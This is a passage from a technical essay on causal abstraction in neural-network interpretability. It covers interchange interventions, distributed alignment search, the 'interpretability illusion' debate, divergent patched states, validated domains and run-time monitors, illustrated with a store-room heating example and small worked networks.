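Only the rocket's path appeared in the model engineers already had. They could have traced it on the circuit diagram, but to tell whether it was dangerous, they would also have needed to know how long the relay takes to close and how long one prong stays connected after the other disconnects. A cautious analyst could have done without these times by treating any path to the engine's off switch as unacceptable.

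Sneak circuit analysis would not have found the other two paths, because it searches for routes in a diagram and those diagrams did not contain them. Someone first had to add to the model the physics of how neighbouring conductors affect each other, which electrical engineers have long known. People had left it out in both cases because digital circuits are supposed to make such small effects irrelevant, and usually do. Researchers have since identified the mechanism in memory, so a designer can now include it and calculate a safe number of accesses. Thompson could offer only candidate mechanisms, so his experiment shows that the model lacked an arrow but not which mechanism the arrow should represent.

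Experiments and analysis also missed different paths. Checkout used the real rocket, but always in the grounded state, so it missed a path that was in the drawings. Thompson and Kim et al. each intervened on real hardware and found paths that were in no drawing. For an engineer with a limited budget, this suggests using the low-level model to look for harmful states among the variables it contains, and physical tests to look for variables it lacks. The tests still have to be severe enough. Opening each row only 1,000 times in all 129 modules would probably have produced no errors, and the memory would have appeared perfectly isolated.

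## Dormant paths in neural networks

Thompson's chip was too complicated to describe in equations, whereas researchers know every equation of a neural network. But they usually lack a high-level model of how the network arrives at its answers, so they propose one and test it by intervening on the network. Some of these interventions have created internal states that no tested input produces. In those states, the output depended on parts of the network that normally have no effect on it.

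### Testing a high-level model on a network

Each layer of a network calculates a list of numbers, its state, from the state of the layer before. A high-level variable rarely corresponds to one of these numbers, so researchers usually look for a direction instead. A direction v is a list of weights whose squares add up to 1, and the value of a state h along v is the weighted sum v·h. Aligning a high-level variable with v means claiming that v·h carries the variable's value.

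Researchers test this claim with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's internal state on one input with the value it takes on another. They run the network on a base input and a source input, then change the base state to

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.

The patched state has the source's value along v and otherwise matches the base state. The remaining layers compute an output from it. In the high-level model, the researchers set the variable to its value on the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of input pairs for which the two models then give the same output.

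Suppose a network takes the four zone temperatures of the store room and outputs "too warm" or "fine". The proposed high-level model calculates their mean, T, and outputs "too warm" if it exceeds 25. With (20, 20, 20, 20) as the base and (30, 30, 30, 30) as the source, T becomes 30 and the high-level output is "too warm". If the patched network gives the same output, the pair counts as a success. But if every input in the test has four equal temperatures, a network that uses only z4 will also score 100%. A test with (10, 10, 10, 50) as the source would reveal the difference, because T would be 20 and z4 would be 50.

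An IIA score therefore depends on which pairs the researchers tried. A set of 10,000 inputs contains 100 million ordered pairs, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers usually estimate IIA from randomly sampled inputs because they can't try every pair.

Researchers can also have a computer find the direction. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes distributed alignment search (DAS), which rotates the axes of the state space, assigns some of the new axes to each high-level variable, and gradually adjusts the rotation to make interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as high as possible. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many axes each variable needs. Both leave the network's weights fixed. The search scores a direction highly if it changes the output in the desired way, whether or not that direction matters on ordinary inputs.

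### A direction that opens a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead researchers. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output y through three neurons:

- h1 = x
- h2 = 0
- h3 = x
- y = 2 × h2 + h3

The output does not depend on h1, so h1 is called causally disconnected, while h2 is called dormant because it is 0 for every input but would affect the output if it changed. Normally, only h3 passes the input on to the output.

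With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the two states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing h3 in the base state with its source value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives h3 no weight. The two states' values along v differ by 4/√2, so patching along v adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

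The output is again 5, even though h3 keeps its old value. The two inputs differ in h1, and the intervention activates the dormant neuron by spreading this difference over h1 and h2. Both directions have an IIA of 100%, so the score cannot show which one normally carries the signal.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how the model uses the order of the two names. In their account, this information travels through the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its results. They found no significant contribution from the MLP block in layer 8, so their diagram had no path through it.

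Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to look for a direction in the block that carried the order of the names. They measured its effect as a percentage reduction in the logit difference, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong names. The logit difference averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. A reduction of 100% would make the two names equally likely, and a larger one would make the wrong name more likely.

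| What they replaced | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Only the rest of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole state of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

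A reduction of 46.7% would lower the odds from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. But replacing the whole state of the block, including its value along the learned direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The ordinary difference between the two sentences therefore does not lower the odds through the block.

The mechanism resembles the one in the three-neuron network. The block's state contains 3,072 numbers, but the block adds only 768 to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its state have no effect on the output. The learned direction combines a disconnected part, which differs strongly between the two sentences, with a part that can affect the output but normally differs much less. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. Such a path can therefore exist even if the block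 has learned nothing.

### The dispute over whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion because the direction appears to carry information that the model does not normally send through it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such effects as facts about how a network represents information, and think interpretability methods should discover them.

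They also object to the test used to detect the illusion, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the effect survives. In the three-neuron network, both sides agree that h3 is a legitimate direction. Yet part of it is disconnected, because raising h3 by 2 while lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without this part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This is 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject h3.

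This figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but it changes the patched state to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and restores the output to 5. The disputed direction v also has its full effect with rescaling, and 40% of it without. Neither version of the test singles out h3 in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader complaint.

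They also point out that the network can be seen as calculating x − x + x, and so copying its input in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between the directions is artificial in their small example, because rotating the axes can swap the directions' roles. They argue that GPT-2 is different because such a rotation would have to mix two separate components, the state of the MLP block and the residual stream.

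The GPT-2 evidence can also be interpreted in two ways. Wu and colleagues interpret an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, because the model performs the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They had seen values around 85% in their own work on Alpaca, a larger language model. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that halves the model's confidence matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

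An IIA of 4.2% is too low to support a high-level model in which the block carries the order of the names. But to claim that there is no path, we would have to show that the block cannot affect the answer in this way, and the 46.7% reduction is evidence that it can. The patched state changes the model's confidence through a block that the diagram leaves out, whether or not we call the direction an illusion.

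### Comparing part of a state with the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines why changing part of a state can have a larger effect than changing all of it. Suppose a state has two coordinates, the output depends only on the second, and the source differs from the base by (1, 0). Copying the whole state leaves the output unchanged. Patching only along the direction halfway between the two axes adds (0.5, 0.5), which raises the output by 0.5. The rest of the change, (0.5, −0.5), would cancel that increase.

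Such a state need not be unusually large. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that patching along a direction produces a state on a sphere whose diameter joins the base and source states, so the patched state is never further from the base than the source is. In the three-neuron network, (3, 2, 1) is exactly as far from the midpoint (3, 0, 3) as the two natural states are, so an alarm that responded only to unusually large states would miss it.

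Researchers compared patching along learned directions with patching the whole state in six small language models on 78 tasks. They divided each sentence into regions, tested each region at every second layer, and measured effects as a percentage of the change produced by replacing the whole input. In one movie review, copying the whole state at a verb produced 9% of that change, while patching along a direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) produced 86%.

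Across all the models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 of them, the learned direction changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another region. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 4%, but one in ten exceeded 43%.

Much of the effect came through attention, which determines how strongly the calculation at one word draws on the states at others. A learned direction can make the last word draw more strongly on an earlier word, even when the ordinary change there would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention fixed, the total effect across the 4,300 places fell by 75%.

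The training objective explains most of the excess. DAS usually rewards a larger effect, so it favours directions that combine an ordinary difference between inputs with a sensitivity that this difference would not normally trigger. When the researchers instead trained a direction to match the effect of the whole state, its effect came close to that target.

However, their comparison would miss some dormant paths. In the three-neuron network, copying the whole state gives an output of 5, and so does patching along v. The activated neuron can be seen only by also looking inside the network.

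### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call a patched state divergent if it lies outside the set of natural states for the class it should represent. Natural states are the states the network produces on inputs from the data distribution. Interventions can easily produce divergent states because they combine parts of different states. In the store room, combining the first three temperatures of (15, 15, 15, 15) with the last of (25, 25, 25, 25) gives (15, 15, 15, 25). Each temperature is familiar, but zone 4 is 7.5 degrees above the mean, so the combination is not well mixed.

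They prove a general version of this point. If the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of its rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a state r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the disc's edge. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every such combination.

Divergence can be harmless. Let ψ be the calculation that turns a state into an output, and let X be a set of states. A change v belongs to the behavioural null-space if

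ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X.

Changing h1 in the three-neuron network has this property. Replacing h3 gives the state (1, 0, 5). No input produces this state, but it differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in h1, so the divergence is harmless. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim researchers want to support. A change might keep the final output the same but alter an intermediate layer, which would matter to a claim about that layer.

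Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural states but affects behaviour after the intervention. It is also pernicious if it causes a dormant behavioural change, which has an effect only in some contexts. For the stock in the store room, (50, 10, 10, 10) is a harmless divergence, while (10, 10, 10, 50) is pernicious.

An intervention can also break a cancellation. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is y = h1 − h2 + h3/2 + h4/2, and h1 and h2 cancel because they are always equal on natural inputs. Copying only h2 from the source (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes y from 1 to −1. The source's output is also −1, so the experiment appears to confirm that h2 carries the answer, although h3 and h4 normally determine it. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely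 in practical networks.

The researchers tested three methods on large language models to see how common divergence is. The first adds the average difference between two groups of states to a state. The second replaces a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each state using a small number of features. The third was Boundless DAS. Measured by the earth mover's distance, all three methods produced states that were further from natural states than natural states were from each other. The researchers stress that this does not make the methods or their conclusions wrong, since some of the divergence may be harmless.

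### The four-input network

Grant and colleagues use a small network to show how an intervention can give the expected answer by an unfamiliar route. The network takes a state (a, b, c, d) and calculates three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The score is the sum of the three units. The network assigns a state to class A if the score is above 0, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states.

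The researchers try to turn B states into A states by adding the difference between the class averages. The average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0), natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0), natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
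| (0, 0, 1, 1), natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), first B state after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), second B state after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions change the class from B to A, as intended, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. Someone who recorded only the class would count the first intervention as a success and might conclude that the network normally recognises class A in this way.

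The second patched state is also new, but it gives the three units the same values as the natural state (1, 0, 1, 0) does. Later layers that receive only those units cannot respond differently to the two states, so we can prove that this divergence is harmless to everything downstream without testing more contexts.

### An effect that depends on context

The first patched state has no such guarantee. To show this, Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value k. Simplifying their equations, we get three class scores:

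- A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B = 0.25
- C = unit 3 + k − 1

The network outputs the class with the highest score, or the earlier class if there is a tie. For the first patched state, A and B both score 0.25, and C scores k − 0.5. The network therefore outputs A when k is 0 but switches to C once k exceeds 0.75.

For natural states, unit 3 is 0, so C scores k − 1. According to the paper, natural states do not produce class C when k is below 1. Its equations give a higher threshold. B always scores 0.25, so k must exceed 1.25 before any natural state switches to C. For the natural A state with a score of 0.5, k must exceed 1.5.

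Between 0.75 and 1.25, the patched state falls into class C, although no natural state does. A researcher who tested the intervention only at k = 0 would see the expected class and miss this. Similarly, the duct from heater 1 in the store room was harmless only while its flap was shut.

Here we can find the threshold by solving an inequality. But in a large language model, the context can include the rest of a long text, and Grant and colleagues say that testing all possible contexts is infeasible. They recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and testing whether an intervention's effect varies with context.

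### Keeping patched states closer to natural ones

They also propose reducing divergence while learning a direction. For each intervention, they collect natural states that have the high-level values the patched state is supposed to have, and average them. They then add a training penalty that grows with the distance and angle between the patched state and this average.

One experiment used a small network trained on artificial states with ten classes, two relevant dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Ordinary DAS gave a divergence of 0.032 along the relevant dimensions and an IIA of 99.7%, while a version of the new method that used only the penalty gave 0.007 and 99.88%. Lower divergence was also associated with higher accuracy when the learned alignment was applied to new classes. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small penalty to Boundless DAS reduced divergence without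 reducing accuracy.

These results suggest that much of the divergence is unnecessary. But Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing it is not guaranteed to remove hidden pathways. A small change can still activate a unit if the state is already close to that unit's threshold, and even a large change has no effect if it lies in the null-space.

The average of several natural states can also behave differently from each of them. In the four-input network, the average of the two natural A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0 and so belongs to class B. If both states had the same high-level values, the penalty would pull patched states towards a target that the network assigns to the wrong class. Closeness to natural states is useful evidence, but researchers still have to establish in which region the high-level model is faithful.

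### Whether ordinary inputs reach these paths

The network's equations include every path, but the high-level models in these examples missed some because researchers validated them only on states that certain inputs produce. Researchers created most of the harmful states by editing the network's internal state. This shows that dormant paths exist and can matter, but not how often an ordinary new input would reach one.

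In some networks, no input can activate the dormant path. In the three-neuron network, h2 is 0 for every x, so someone who knows the equations can rule out influence through h2 even for untested inputs, as long as nobody edits the state or the weights. In the four-input network, whether an input can activate unit 3 depends on the earlier layers, which the example leaves out. If some input can produce (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), it will activate unit 3 without anyone editing the state.

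In GPT-2, copying the MLP block's whole state from one sentence to another did not reduce the model's preference for the right name. At the 4,300 places found by Tanyel and Ayvaz, the estimated effect of whole-state patching had a median upper limit of 0.1%. In these language models, ordinary differences between the tested sentences therefore seem to have little effect through these paths.

However, those sentences came from particular tasks, often with fixed templates. They are weak evidence about other kinds of text, or about text written to produce a harmful state. Even for inputs of the same kind, a unit that is inactive on 10,000 random samples could, at 95% confidence, be active on up to about 3 in 10,000 inputs. An activation monitor, which checks internal states during operation, could look for such cases.

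Editing a model's weights can also activate a previously dormant path on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues studied ROME, a method that changes a fact in a language model by altering the weights of one MLP block, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They found that interventions along a single direction could often approximate these edits, and that the approximations lost almost all their effect without the disconnected part of the direction. This could explain why ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

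After such an edit, a user can activate the new path just by asking where the Eiffel Tower is. A high-level model that researchers validated before the edit may no longer apply, even on the inputs they tested, because the edit changed the low-level equations.

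## Finding the domain in which an abstraction has been validated

To rely on a high-level model, people need to know in which low-level states it is right. In the store room, no range of T can describe those states, because T = 20 has both safe and harmful realisations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) calls the set of all realisations of one high-level value a fibre. The boundary of the domain therefore has to run through the fibre of T = 20. Felekis and colleagues use the term abstraction context for the set of environments and interventions over which someone evaluates an abstraction. The modeller still has to choose that set, and can support the choice with a proof, tests, or a boundary that a program learns from test results.

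### Three kinds of domain in the store room

The engineers know the equation for the stock, so they can prove that the model with no arrow is right in every state with z4 at or below 30 and wrong in all others. This domain is larger than the one they tested, because it includes (50, 10, 10, 10). But the proof depends on the low-level model, so it would fail if someone installed the infrared lamps.

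Without the equation, they could test the room. Suppose they record 3,000 well-mixed states and find the stock in good condition every time. They then know 3,000 states in which the two models agreed, and have some reason to expect agreement in similar states.

To learn a boundary, they need failures as well as successes. Suppose they also test the stove in zone 4, which always spoils the stock and leaves one zone about 30 degrees from the mean. The spread r is the largest difference between any zone's temperature and the mean. A program searches for a limit on r that separates the good days from the bad ones. The well-mixed states have a spread of at most 2, so any limit between 2 and 30 fits the records perfectly. The program picks the midpoint, 16.

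| Zone temperatures (°C) | Stock | Proof (z4 ≤ 30) | Tests (well-mixed states) | Learned rule (r < 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (19, 21, 20, 20) | sound | inside | similar states tested | inside |
| (50, 10, 10, 10) | sound | inside | nothing similar tested | outside |
| (22, 22, 22, 31) | spoiled | outside | nothing similar tested | inside |
| (10, 10, 10, 50) | spoiled | outside | nothing similar tested | outside |

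The learned rule is too cautious about the second state, which leads to an unnecessary inspection. It is also wrong about the third, where the spread is only 6.75, and the stock is lost as a result. The program's records included no spreads between 2 and 30, so they gave no evidence about where in that gap the boundary should lie.

### A proved domain in a small network

Proof is also possible for a small enough neural network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that takes two pairs of numbers and answers "yes" if the numbers are equal in both pairs or in neither. In the high-level model, one variable records whether the first pair is equal, another records whether the second pair is, and the output compares the two variables.

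The network's first layer has two units for each pair. For the first pair they are max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), which add up to the gap a between the two numbers. The second pair has a gap b. If we take the last two output weights as negative, which the example needs in order to work, the network calculates

y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

and answers "yes" when y is 0. If every input is 0 or 1, each gap is 0 or 1. Equal gaps give y = 0, and unequal gaps give y = 0.01. An interchange intervention on one pair's units only replaces one gap with another, so the two models agree on all 16 inputs and after every such intervention. Nobody has to test them.

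The formula also shows when the network disagrees with the high-level model. Suppose the inputs can be any numbers, and the pairs are (0, 200) and (0, 1). The numbers within each pair differ, so the answer should be "yes", but y = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01 and the network answers "no". It makes this mistake whenever both gaps are positive and one is more than 199 times the other.

The proof is also limited to the realisations that inputs produce. The abstraction map treats the first pair as equal if its two units have equal values, which on any input happens only when both are 0. If someone sets both to 1, the map still classifies the pair as equal, but the rest of the network responds as if the gap were 2. As in the store room on Tuesday, a familiar high-level value has an unfamiliar realisation.

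### What a run of successful tests can show

For larger systems people usually have to rely on tests. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, we can reject any p that would make this chance smaller than 0.05, so the upper bound on p satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1%.

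This is weak support for a claim about a protected variable that the system puts at risk every day. To keep the chance of losing the stock within a year below 1%, the manager needs a daily failure rate below about 0.0027%. Showing a rate that low at 95% confidence takes about 110,000 trials without a failure, or 300 years at one trial a day.

The trials also have to be independent. If the engineers take 3,000 hourly readings but the staff change the dials only once a week, the readings cover about 18 dial settings. The upper bound on the share of harmful settings is then about 15%.

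The bound holds only for the distribution that produced the trials, so it gives the engineers no information about (10, 10, 10, 50), which could not have appeared among their 3,000 states.

### Bucketing inputs by consistency

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 78% could mean that a high-level model fails at random or on one particular kind of input. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort a network's inputs to find out which.

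The researchers first discard the inputs that the network answers wrongly, so that any remaining failures are failures of the interpretation. They then choose a part of the network's state that might carry the high-level variable, either by using distributed alignment search (DAS) or by patching a whole state. They run interchange interventions on every pair of inputs. A pair is interchange-consistent if the network's output matches the high-level prediction whichever input is the source.

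The results form an interchangeability graph, in which each input is a point and a line joins each consistent pair. If lines join every pair in a group, the abstraction holds exactly on that group. Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, and a few inconsistent pairs could split a large group into smaller ones. Li and colleagues therefore look for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are consistent. Their program starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn, repeatedly adds whichever input keeps the proportion highest, and stops when any addition would bring it below 98%. It keeps the largest group as a bucket and can repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

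Finally, they train a classifier to predict the bucket of an input that was not in the graph. The classifier can use features a person has labelled or features from inside the network.

They illustrate the method with GPT-2 Small, which they trained to evaluate "(o1 and o2) or o3", where o1, o2 and o3 are each true or false. DAS found a direction that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. Almost all the inputs in the first bucket had "o1 and o2" false. For those inputs the answer is o3, so a direction that carries only o3 can't be told apart from one that carries the answer. T can likewise be mistaken for z4 as long as the room is well mixed. When the researchers added "o1 and o2" to the high-level model as a separate variable and repeated the search, they recovered the rest of the calculation.

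### Results on language models

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model, ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", then asked it who filled a particular container. In their high-level model, the network finds the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the name there. They built a graph from 512 prompts that the network answered correctly, and only 24% of the pairs were consistent.

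The well-interpreted bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one. A classifier that used only the position of the queried statement selected inputs with an IIA of 90%, and 81% of their pairs were consistent. A pair is consistent only if it succeeds in both directions, and two independent 90% chances would both succeed 81% of the time. A classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder reached an IIA of 98%, with 97% of pairs consistent. The network's internal state therefore contained better information than the position about where the abstraction holds.

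In the third experiment, Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for a part of its state that carries a city's language but not its country, continent or time zone. The best candidate had an IIA of 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were consistent. However, IIA was about 98% among English-speaking cities and similarly high among Spanish-speaking ones. A classifier assigned new cities to the right bucket 90% of the time.

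The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If both cities are English-speaking, replacing one city's language with the other's should leave the answer unchanged, so an intervention that did nothing would pass every time. Li and colleagues conclude that the candidate separates a few large language groups and does not represent language in general. The position experiment is better evidence of a valid domain, because its bucket contains several positions and the interventions should change the answer.

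The 98% threshold also allows a group to contain inputs that are inconsistent with every other input. A group of 200 inputs has 19,900 pairs. Two such inputs make 397 pairs inconsistent, which still leaves just above 98% consistent. The program adds inputs as long as the group stays above the threshold, so it may well include such cases. This hardly matters to a researcher who wants to understand a network, but if a protected variable depends on the result, those two inputs need a separate explanation.

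Li and colleagues tested their classifiers on unseen inputs from the same distribution. They needed new inputs because they had selected each bucket for its low failure rate and could not fairly measure that rate on the same data. But the new prompts about containers followed the same template and also had ten statements. The tenth statement seems to have been included in the good bucket because it came last. In a prompt with 20 statements, it would be in the middle, but the position rule would still place it in that bucket.

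### Different models for different inputs

Bucketing leaves some inputs without a good explanation. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) assigns different high-level models to different inputs. For the store room, a combined model might predict that the stock is sound whenever the four heaters have equal settings, and use z4 when someone has lit the stove.

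In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The network might add any two of the numbers first and then the remaining one, and each choice of pair gives a different causal model. A trivial model adds all three in one step, so it doesn't specify any intermediate computation. In the middle layers, the trivial model had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), but each of the other models was only partly accurate.

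They define the strength of a hypothesis as the proportion of inputs it assigns to a non-trivial model, and measure its faithfulness with IIA. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. To find a better compromise, their program sets a minimum faithfulness and searches for the largest set of inputs on which any one model meets it. It assigns those inputs to that model, then repeats with the remaining inputs.

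In another task, GPT-2 Small evaluated logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. At 100% faithfulness, each single model in one comparison covered at most half of the inputs, while a combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%, although each of its parts covered less than half. When the researchers lowered the required faithfulness to 80%, every model covered all the inputs.

Earlier researchers looked for the largest set of inputs on which an abstraction holds perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because one failed intervention excludes an input. For a protected variable, that rigidity is an advantage, because a manager who accepted 80% faithfulness could apply the model in every state but would not know which of its predictions were wrong.

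With only 64 inputs, the researchers could also test every pair instead of a sample. For these inputs, their result at 100% faithfulness is as good as a proof. It covers interventions between inputs assigned to the same model, but not between inputs assigned to different models.

### Several explanations for the same results

Even perfect agreement throughout a domain may not identify the right high-level model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to calculate XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 parts of the network that could each calculate XOR alone. The units of each part could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, making 45,543 explanations in total. Two different algorithms for XOR could also both be located in the network with a perfect IIA,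 in 159 ways altogether. When they repeated the search on other networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one such match.

One could reply that an explanation needs only to predict and control what a network does, so it doesn't matter if several succeed. This is a good reply inside the validated domain. In the well-mixed states of the store room, the following rules are all correct:

- The stock never spoils.
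- It spoils if T exceeds 30.
- It spoils if z1 exceeds 30.
- It spoils if z4 exceeds 30.

The first rule gives a diagram with no arrow to the stock, and the others put the arrow in three different places. A manager whose room is always well mixed can use any of them. But the rules give different predictions for unfamiliar realisations, so their shared success inside the domain is no reason to trust the first rule's diagram outside it.

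Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove more generally that if researchers may use any reversible map to look for high-level variables in a network's state, they can match any algorithm to any network that performs the task. The proof makes further assumptions, chiefly that different inputs always produce different states and that each layer has some state that leads to each output. Roughly, the map can then act as a lookup table. It can identify the input from the state and, after an intervention, select a state that gives the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

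They found the same problem in practice on the name-completion task from the GPT-2 experiments. With a flexible enough map, they reached an IIA of 100% on untrained language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all.

### Testing new cases and restricting the map

A good map should also work on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. Their maps for random networks had passed a test on held-out sentences from the same distribution, so that test had not exposed the problem. This is also a reason to be cautious about classifiers that have passed only that kind of test.

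Researchers can also restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues found that with linear maps, IIA followed a network's actual ability more closely as training progressed. They suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly, but admit that they cannot formally justify preferring this assumption. Geiger and colleagues also treat whether a system implements an algorithm as relative to a class of permitted maps. They report that rotating the axes was enough to reveal the algorithm in one trained network.

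However, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. Much like the learned direction in GPT-2, a linear map can join a direction that distinguishes two kinds of input to an unrelated direction that changes the output. In the store room, someone could create a similar link by reading the thermometer in zone 1 and adjusting heater 4 to match. Changes in zone 1 would then affect the stock, but only through that person.

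They found such a link in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. They looked for a variable that records whether to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens. They could not find one with rotations, but with a slightly more flexible linear map they found a direction that changed the tens digit as predicted. They then removed the two dimensions the map used. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, although about 45% of two-digit sums involve a carry. The network might have a second copy of the carry elsewhere, but it did not depend on this one.

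Removing a supposed variable is therefore a useful check on an explanation that has passed its interchange tests. Another check is to find a state on which the surviving explanations disagree. The store-room engineers would learn almost nothing from a 3,001st well-mixed state, because all four rules predict sound stock. If they put one cheap crate in zone 4 and set the zones to (22, 22, 22, 31), the crate would spoil, and they could reject every rule except the one about z4.

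## Checking at run time whether a new state lies in that domain

Knowing the validated domain helps the manager only if something detects when the room's state leaves it. A run-time monitor checks during operation whether the current or predicted state meets stated conditions. In the store room, the condition might be that every zone is within 2 °C of the mean.

### What a monitor has to measure

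If two states produce the same measurements, a monitor has to accept both or reject both. The table compares a monitor that receives only T with one that has a thermometer in each zone. In the last row, infrared lamps have warmed the air to 20 °C and the crates to 45 °C.

| Zone temperatures (°C) | Stock | T between 15 and 25 | Every zone within 2 °C of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 20, 20, 20), from heaters | sound | passes | passes |
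| (50, 10, 10, 10) | sound | passes | fails |
| (10, 10, 10, 50) | spoiled | passes | fails |
| (20, 20, 20, 20), from infrared lamps | spoiled | passes | passes |

With four thermometers, the monitor correctly rejects (10, 10, 10, 50), because zone 4 is 30 degrees from the mean. But it also makes two errors: it rejects a harmless state and accepts the room with the lamps. Changing the 2-degree limit cannot fix the second error, because the air temperatures in that room are exactly those of an ordinary day, so the manager would need a thermometer inside a crate.

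The spread gives an earlier warning than an alarm that sounds when z4 exceeds 30. That alarm would avoid the unnecessary rejection, but it would sound only after the stock had spoiled. Suppose every zone starts at 20 °C and a stove heats zone 4 by 1 degree a minute, leaving the others unchanged. Zone 4 is 2 degrees above the mean once it reaches about 22.7 °C, and the stock spoils 7.3 minutes later. Checking every 5 minutes leaves at least 2.3 minutes to put out the stove, but checking every 10 minutes may be too late.

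### Monitors derived from a safety proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses this timing problem for computer-controlled physical systems. It starts with a model of the controller and the physics, and a proof that the model never reaches an unsafe state. A theorem prover then derives from the model the conditions to check while the real system runs.

Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the amount of water, m the tank's capacity, f the net inflow, and ε the longest time between two control decisions. The controller may choose any inflow that satisfies

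−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

The upper limit keeps the tank from overflowing before the next decision. If a 1-litre tank holds 0.6 litres and the controller decides every 2 seconds, the highest permitted inflow is 0.2 litres per second.

The method produces up to three monitors:

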